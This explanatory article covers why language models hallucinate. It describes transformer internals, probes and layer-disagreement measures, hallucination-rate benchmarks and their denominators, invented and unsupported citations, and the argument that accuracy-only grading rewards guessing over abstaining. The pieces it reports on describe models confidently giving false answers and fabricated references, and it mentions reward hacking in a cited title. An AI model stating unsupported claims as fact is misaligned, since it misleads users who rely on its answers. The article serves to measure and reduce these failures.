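# Why language models hallucinate or break down when their internal representations are inconsistent, and how this is measured

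## What do hallucination, fragmentation and internal inconsistency mean?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its claimed source. Models can also give different answers to the same question, and occasionally their text breaks down into loops or nonsense.

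One group of explanations attributes hallucination to inconsistencies among the numbers a model computes internally. For instance, the right answer may be detectable midway through the computation but missing from the output. The main rival explanation is that training and grading reward guessing, and a model that guesses will often be wrong even without such inconsistencies. Comparing these explanations requires some knowledge of what a model computes between question and answer.

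### From a question to a token

When a language model is given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in a small model such as LLaMA-3-8B. A token's hidden state is its list of numbers at a given layer.

Each layer changes the hidden state by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two parts that do the adding. An attention block moves information between positions: it gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, and adds a weighted mix of their transformed states to the current state. A feed-forward block works on each position alone, and one common reading treats it as a lookup table, in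 which patterns in the state switch on stored directions that the block then adds. In symbols, the state after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

For the Australian question, attention might bring "capital" and "Australia" together at the last position, and a feed-forward block might add something that favours Canberra. The hidden state is therefore a running total. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that it is also the only channel that carries information between blocks across layers and positions. If one block computes something like doubt, a later block can use it only if the doubt is in that total.

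In the readout, which follows the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state. It then multiplies this state entry by entry with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and sums the products to get that token's score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but for a small example, suppose the final state is (2, 1) and there are only three candidate tokens.

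| Token | Stored vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 57% |
| Canberra | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 35% |
| Melbourne | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 8% |

The correct token trails its strongest rival by half a point, which gives a selection margin of −0.5.

The last step is to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the one with the top score, so this toy model would output "Sydney" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a hundred runs would produce roughly 57 Sydneys, 35 Canberras and 8 Melbournes. Commercial systems usually narrow the list of tokens before sampling. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the method for Claude, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. With a threshold of 0.9, the toy model would drop Melbourne, since Sydney and Canberra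 already cover 92%. The system then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

The same logits can thus produce a repeatable mistake under greedy decoding and varying answers under sampling. A model's answers may vary from run to run just because its probability distribution is spread out, without any internal inconsistency.

### Four ways an output can fail

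The simplest failure is a factual error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbots ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was believable but wrong, and none gave the right year.

A claim can also be a hallucination because it contradicts a source that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, which a model summarises as saying that the regulator rejected it. The claim can even be true. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the user provides a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers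 Paris, which is factually correct but still a hallucination because the question was about the document.

Text breakdown is a separate problem, in which a single output contains loops, broken syntax or nonsense. On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began sending users phrases like "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type", quoted in PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024). OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to code that produced incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips, which made the system pick slightly wrong token numbers. In August 2025 a misconfigured server caused a similar problem in Claude, and according to Anthropic some people who asked questions in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Neither incident is evidence of a conflict among the model's representations, and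 faults of this kind have to be ruled out before nonsense can be explained by such a conflict.

The remaining failure is scatter, where answers differ in meaning when someone repeats or rewords the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. Differences in phrasing alone do not count as scatter, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so measures of scatter such as semantic entropy have to compare meanings and not strings. Semantic entropy is the spread of sampled answers after they are grouped by meaning. Error-incoherence, another measure of scatter, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between attempts.

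"Hallucination" here covers factual errors and claims that a given source does not support. "Fragmentation" here means output that does not hold together, including both text breakdown and scatter, though it is not a standard technical term. The categories overlap but are not the same. The three birthdays are both factual errors and scatter, but a model that outputs "Sydney" on every attempt is wrong without scatter.

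Bang and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish hallucination from factuality. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input, whether or not it is true. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they classify the answer as outdated, not hallucinated; under the definition used here, it is a factual error. A practical argument for this distinction is that the two problems need different remedies, since teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces invention but adds no knowledge. A drawback is that the definition depends on the contents of the training data, which outsiders can rarely check. The choice of definition matters when comparing scores because it directly shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes.

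Critics of the word "hallucination" object that it likens software to a person with disordered perception. Some of them prefer "confabulation", the psychological term for filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring variant. Their definition excludes misconceptions that a model learned in training and repeats every time.

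### Instruments for looking inside

People can't interpret a hidden state by looking at it, so every claim about the inside of a model depends on a measurement method. The simplest method, called the logit lens, applies the model's final readout to a hidden state from a middle layer to see which token that state favours. This is possible because hidden states have the same length at every layer.

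A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a property such as whether a statement is true. Researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the hidden state at one layer, and fit a set of weights. The probe multiplies each number in the state by its weight, sums the results and converts the sum into a probability. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, repeated an earlier experiment of this type on LLaMA-3-8B. Their probes predicted whether the text in a prompt conflicted with what the model had learned in training, and at the thirteenth layer they were right about 80% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Such a result shows that the information can be extracted from the hidden states, but Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) caution in *Calibrating Reasoning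 in Language Models with Internal Consistency* that the model may not use it.

The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for falsehood gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true answers 0.6 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in three of the four possible false-true pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC measures only ranking, so a probe with a high AUC can still raise too many alarms if its threshold is badly chosen.

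A probe finds only what its labels specify, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without concept labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many features match recognisable concepts. One might be active mostly on text about bridges, another on the names of famous people. People name each feature afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly, and the name can fit loosely.

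Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, using only the model's output probabilities. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity does not show that a text is true, because a model can give high probability to a common misconception written in ordinary prose.

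All of these instruments are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model or probe was trained on and the inputs it is later given. A truth probe trained on trivia questions may rely on a pattern found only in trivia and so fail on medical questions. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in one of their comparison methods, a classifier that predicted from the final hidden state whether an answer was correct. It performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. This is a problem because a warning would be most useful on unfamiliar inputs.

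### Four senses of internal inconsistency

Internal inconsistency is disagreement between a model's representations, or between an internal signal and the output. Researchers use this and similar terms for at least four different kinds of disagreement, and evidence for one kind is not necessarily evidence for another.

Disagreement between layers is the easiest kind of inconsistency to measure. Xie and colleagues decode a prediction from every layer and calculate the share of earlier layers whose prediction matches the final one. If a 32-layer model ends on "Sydney", and 21 of the 31 earlier layers also decode to "Sydney", the score is 21/31, or 0.68. In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) compare the hidden states directly. They average the states over a span of text, calculate one minus the cosine of the angle between each middle layer and the next, and average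 the results. The two scores can diverge because a hidden state can change direction a lot while still decoding to the same token. Some change between layers is normal, since a layer that left the state unchanged would have no effect. Decoding also introduces disagreement of its own. In one test, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of over 90% whatever the context, so Xie and colleagues had to rebalance each layer's predictions before comparing them.

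Disagreement between wordings means that two phrasings of one question lead to hidden states that support different answers. In the toy model, changing only the instruction line might raise Canberra's logit from 2.5 to 3.1 and flip the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) collect such pairs by keeping the question fixed and varying only the formatting and the instruction around it, until one prompt succeeds and another fails on the same fact. They can then copy hidden states from the successful run into the failing one and see what changes. This kind of disagreement makes answers vary across wordings. Answers can also vary when one identical prompt is sampled repeatedly, but that is a different effect, because the logits for the first token of the answer are the same every time.

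The comparison may instead be between different points in a conversation. Suppose a truth probe classifies "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true at the start of a chat, but as false after the user has insisted for ten turns that the capital is Sydney. The internal representation, or at least the part the probe measures, has changed. This can happen because attention feeds every earlier turn into the current hidden state.

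The last sense is a mismatch between an internal signal and the output. For example, a probe may indicate that an answer is probably wrong while the text states it without hedging, or the correct token may be decodable from the middle layers but not ranked first at the readout. Ruscio and Thompson study the second case and distinguish "read" (whether the correct token can be decoded partway through the model) from "write" (whether the readout ranks it first). They avoid describing this as the model knowing one thing and saying another, because reasonable tests of what a model "knows" give conflicting results about which facts count as known.

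All four differ from contradictory text. An essay that names Canberra as the capital in one paragraph and Sydney in another contradicts itself, yet the model's layers may have agreed almost perfectly at each of those words. A model can also write a smooth, self-consistent but false biography while a probe of its internal states detects the falsehood at every sentence. Researchers do not always keep this distinction. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies "internal consistency" to agreement among finished responses, among token choices and among hidden states. By that definition, a model that gives two different answers to one question is internally inconsistent, whatever its hidden states.

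## How often do current models hallucinate, and how is that counted?

Testers calculate published hallucination rates by asking a model questions, grading its answers and dividing one count by another, without examining the model's hidden states. For leading models in 2026, the rates range from 4% to well over half. Much of that spread comes from the choice of questions and denominator, so readers need to know both to interpret a rate.

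### Three rates from one set of answers

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 30. The 10 wrong answers are 10% of all questions, 14% of the 70 it attempted, and 25% of the 40 it did not answer correctly. Any of these percentages can be reported as "the hallucination rate".

Now suppose an updated version can answer 20 of the questions that the old one declined, and still gets the same 10 wrong.

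| Wrong answers divided by | Old version (60 right, 10 wrong, 30 declined) | New version (80 right, 10 wrong, 10 declined) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10% | 10% |
| Questions attempted | 14% | 11% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 25% | 50% |

The new version is clearly better, yet its share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly has doubled, because it has fewer questions left to decline. That share measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The share of attempted answers that are wrong is closer to what most users want to know, which is how likely the answer they see is to be wrong.

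### Questions answered from memory

The denominator in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by a company that compares AI models, is the number of questions not answered correctly. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, gives the set-up: the model answers 3,000 questions in its own words, once each, without web search or other tools. The questions are private, which makes it harder for the answers to leak into training data. They cover law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Each answer counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the rate is

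incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In early December 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rates, at 4% each. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon's rate as 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon therefore answered at most 55 of every 100 questions wrongly or not at all. The rate is the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, so it gave at most about 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions (4.2% of 55).

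Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, had the highest accuracy, at 79%. The benchmark's net score is roughly the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per hundred questions. Fable's net score was 67, so about 12 answers in a hundred were wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions in a hundred that it didn't answer correctly, which is about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

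Fable, the most accurate model on the test, has a hallucination rate more than ten times Carbon's. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable leads on the net score, which lets one wrong answer cancel one right answer. If Carbon's accuracy is only 45%, it overtakes Fable when a wrong answer outweighs more than about three and a half right ones, as it might for a pharmacist checking a dose. The threshold is lower if Carbon's accuracy is higher. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, included a penalty for wrong guesses because most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer.

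A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B placed third in December with a rate of 8%, and in June Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. These models have one or two billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which is tiny by current standards. By the formula, a rate of 1% means that MiniCPM5-1B declined or partly answered almost every question it did not get right.

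Between April and December 2026, the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis fell from 17% to 4%, and the highest accuracy rose from 57% to 79%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test's original 6,000 questions, which a language model had generated from academic and industry sources. It removed those that had become too easy, added new ones and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so easier questions cannot explain the rise in accuracy. The fall in the lowest hallucination rate is harder to interpret because both the questions and the leading model changed. The test also asks each question only once, so it cannot show whether a model gets the same question wrong on some attempts and right on others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found this inconsistency even in top models.

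### Claims backed by citations

Long answers with references can fail in more ways than short ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic on trial for assault had said the night before the crime that he was leaving for a city 1,000 miles away, and the model must explain whether a witness may repeat this in court. Another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

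In subjects other than programming, a language model first splits each answer into single checkable claims, which are graded separately. For each claim, the grading system searches the web up to five times, opens the full text of promising sources, including PDFs, and passes the most relevant passages to GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini judges whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one answer cited a real paper about the SimpleQA benchmark for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim failed because the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, with at most five claims checked per answer and 1,500 per subject.

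A programming answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one invented package, import or function call. The table gives the rates, as percentages of 600 answers, for the two models that Fan and colleagues ran both with and without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
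| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Both models date from late 2025, and their successors may well do better, since Fan and colleagues found that stronger models hallucinated less within each company's range. The averages need some care because they are simple means across the four subjects, which mix a share of claims with a share of whole answers. An answer containing ten function calls has ten chances to fail.

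Web search helped most with research and medical questions, and it was much better at fixing references than at fixing what the model wrote about them. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus's share with unsupported content fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. The rate was two or three points higher with search in two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2-thinking on law and Opus on programming.

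Gaps that small may be noise. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 research claims by hand, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions, so some of these are hard even for people. This much disagreement could make the ranking of two similar models unreliable, but it is very unlikely to produce a drop of fifty points.

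Hallucination rates also rose from one turn to the next in the subjects that required citations, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came back in later ones. More reasoning before the answer gave mixed results. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off and on 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at all three settings. Stronger reasoning tended to produce longer answers with more references, so there were more claims that could be wrong.

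### Questions about a supplied document

Other tests supply the source and check whether the model relies on it. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, uses questions about metrics that do not appear in the document. A model fails a question if it fabricates evidence for the missing metric. The benchmark has 204 questions, with material at the beginning, middle and end of the context window, the span of text a model can take in at once. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent that can work in several steps, scored 100%.

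The software company Vectara instead asks models to summarise a supplied text, and counts the share of summaries that contain something the text does not support. It has since moved its public leaderboard to a larger and harder set of documents. In a snapshot from May 2026, reproduced by CodingFleet, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10.4%, about three times its failure rate of 3.4% on HALC-Bench. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 12.0%, slightly worse than the 9.8% of the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. On HalluHard, by contrast, Opus 4.5 did much better than Haiku 4.5. Staying within a short text and recalling obscure facts with references are evidently different skills.

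### Why rates from different tests do not compare

The hallucination rate measured for OpenAI's GPT-5 family depends heavily on the questions. Fan and colleagues note that the rate is as low as about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web search. On their own test, GPT-5 without search had a rate of 71.8%. Half of that test's research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and a true claim still fails if the cited source does not support it.

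Test questions stop being informative once models can answer nearly all of them. TruthfulQA, from 2022, tested whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and the later SimpleQA tested them on short factual questions. With web search, GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of the test's questions are faulty, so this is close to the highest score a model could be expected to get.

Web search can also change the gap between two models' scores. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results from Google's FACTS test suite. On questions answered from memory, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%, a gap of 25 points. On the part of the suite that allows web search, they scored 77.7% and 73.2%, so the memory scores would be little help in choosing a model to use with search.

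How readily a model abstains may have the largest effect, and a single instruction can change it. In *Calling the AI bluff*, the online marketplace Earn an Honest Dollar tested whether models invent details missing from a web page. Each page contained a decoy, such as an old price where no current price appeared, and the correct response was to leave the field empty. The 16 models invented values for 20.2% of the missing fields when told to leave them empty and not to guess, and for 70.7% without that instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol invented 6 of 36 values with the instruction and 30 of 36 without it. The test was small, with one run per model, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance, and the models and pages were the same in both conditions.

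The measured hallucination rate also depends on the kind of question testers use to provoke a refusal. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item did not exist. They guessed more often about obscure real items, perhaps because they had learned something about the subject in training but not enough to answer. A benchmark built on invented names will therefore tend to give lower hallucination rates than one built on obscure facts, even for the same model.

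### Fewer invented references

Models have improved most clearly by citing fewer works that do not exist. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) gives 18% for GPT-4. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the original prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a reference.

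Queen and Zou re-ran 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 newer models. They class the finding that models invent references as "expired", which means that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. The original effect was 55%, so the trend could still be as high as 11%, and some models still invent references. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the results for the best models as at or approaching zero. Queen and Zou class two related failures, invented software packages and hallucination in niche subjects, as weakened but still present.

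Hallucination rates have not fallen steadily. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts, with more than 8,000 citations checked against legal databases. The share of invented citations fell substantially between GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4o models, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so courts have more to check even when the rate is steady.

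Models also cite real sources that do not support their claims. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6% of the provisions did not exist, but 45.2% were real provisions that did not support the claim. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model. This resembles the HalluHard results with web search, where unsupported content remained common even though faulty references had become uncommon. Such errors are harder to catch than invented citations, because a reader who looks up the provision will find it.

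Even if the rate of false references falls, their total number can rise if people use the models more. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large research archives. Non-existent references rose sharply once language models came into wide use, and were conservatively estimated at 146,932 in 2025. They were spread thinly over many papers, and were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Those papers predate the newest models that Queen and Zou tested, so the yearly total may since have fallen. But preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the non-existent references, and the rest remain in the literature that researchers and AI systems use.

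## Why does training produce confident errors?

Language models learn mainly by imitating text, and imitation produces some false statements even when a model's internal representations are consistent. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns this "base model" into an assistant, using further examples and rewards for good answers. According to the statistical account of hallucination, pretraining makes plausible falsehoods likely, and later grading rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

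### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a calibrated base model must produce falsehoods at a certain rate about what they call arbitrary facts. These are facts that no rule lets a model work out from other text, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Whether 572 is smaller than 120,523 is not an arbitrary fact, because a model can work it out from the rules for comparing numbers.

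A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up, on average, about that share of real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards this kind of calibration, which concerns how often statements occur.

Suppose a fifth of true statements about lunches concern lunches missing from the training text. About a fifth of a calibrated model's statements about lunches will then concern such lunches. The text gives the model no basis for distinguishing true statements about them from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

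Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the unseen share. If 20 of 100 bird sightings are of species recorded only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the hallucination rate is therefore the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections that are usually small. If half the lunch posts appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its lunch statements, even if every training document were true.

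### From writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues generalised this result in their 2025 paper by comparing the task of generating a valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume the training text comes only from V. In the judging task, called Is-It-Valid, half the items are valid texts, sampled according to how often they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random from E.

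Any base model can be used for this task. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The paper's Corollary 1 then holds for every base model:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misclassifies.
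- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts in real writing.

The factor of two arises in both kinds of misclassification. If the model accepts an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the test, 1/(2|E|). If it rejects valid texts, the factor follows from calibration, which requires the model's total probability below the threshold to match that of real text to within δ. Valid texts below the threshold hold at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, since each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors. Because valid texts make up half the test, the rejected ones have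 twice as much probability in real text as they have weight in the test.

Suppose 100 people are mentioned equally often in real text, but none of their birthdays appear in the training sample. There are 36,500 possible statements of the form "X was born on day Y", of which 100 are true and 36,400 are false. The model has no information about the dates, so it gives each statement a probability of 1/36,500. That is below the threshold of 1/36,400, so it classifies them all as false. It is therefore wrong about the true statements, which make up half of the test, and err_iiv is 0.5. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The bound is 1 − 0.003, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

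Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. They show that it equals how steeply the training loss changes when all probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ were large, this simple rescaling would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to find such improvements.

Real text mixes famous people with obscure ones. For this case they prove a version of the once-seen argument that includes questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

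err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of those examples whose question no other example answers. min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Suppose the training text states a birthday a billion times, and 200 million of those statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then sr is 0.2, since birthdays that appear many times, such as Einstein's, don't count toward it. The two corrections come to about 0.01, so a calibrated model gets at least 18.9% of birthday questions wrong if each person comes up in the questions as often as in the text.

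If this argument is right, a model's wrong answers should also vary between attempts. A model that gives every date the same probability will give a different date on almost every attempt, much as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday.

### Why grading rewards guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer whenever it would otherwise invent a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

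*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, shows this effect by comparing two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower score in the first run was due to declining questions rather than to less knowledge.

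Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline.

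Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each test question, so that a model can adjust to it, and adding these penalties to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test would have little effect if all the other tests still rewarded guessing.

### How far the account reaches

The bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system has a large δ because its output no longer matches the frequencies of real text. Post-training also moves models away from calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before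 reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding its outputs, and less so afterwards.

A model can have a large δ while judging its own knowledge accurately. A chatbot could identify exactly which of its answers are at least 75% likely to be correct, decline to give the others, and still be miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. Only calibration in their sense, which means matching the frequencies of text, conflicts with avoiding hallucination.

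The once-seen argument assumes error-free training text, which makes it stronger, since real text contains falsehoods that a model may also copy. However, the argument explains only some of the errors people complain about. Scholarly references usually appear several times, in bibliographies, on web pages and in library indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical need for models to invent them, yet more than half of ChatGPT's references were fake in 2023. They also see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because it can check its answer against the document.

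The general bound does cover such errors. If a model cannot separate real references from invented ones, err_iiv is high and so is the error rate, but the bound does not explain why the model cannot separate them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. Some failures also disappear with a better method. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Neither argument predicts which individual questions a chatbot will decline after post-training, which depends on mechanisms inside the model.

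The evidence is better for arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the predicted relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data.

### What happens when the scoring changes

If the claim about grading is right, models scored differently should hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues tested part of this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard lowered every model's score when only accuracy counted, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. Under a stated penalty of 1 point per error, it raised every model's score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

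Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard, since GPT-5 scored only 0.05 when it was told about neither the penalty nor given the safeguard. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. They were too confident to use the rule well. The experiment shows which systems would rank higher on a different leaderboard, but not whether developers would build them in response.

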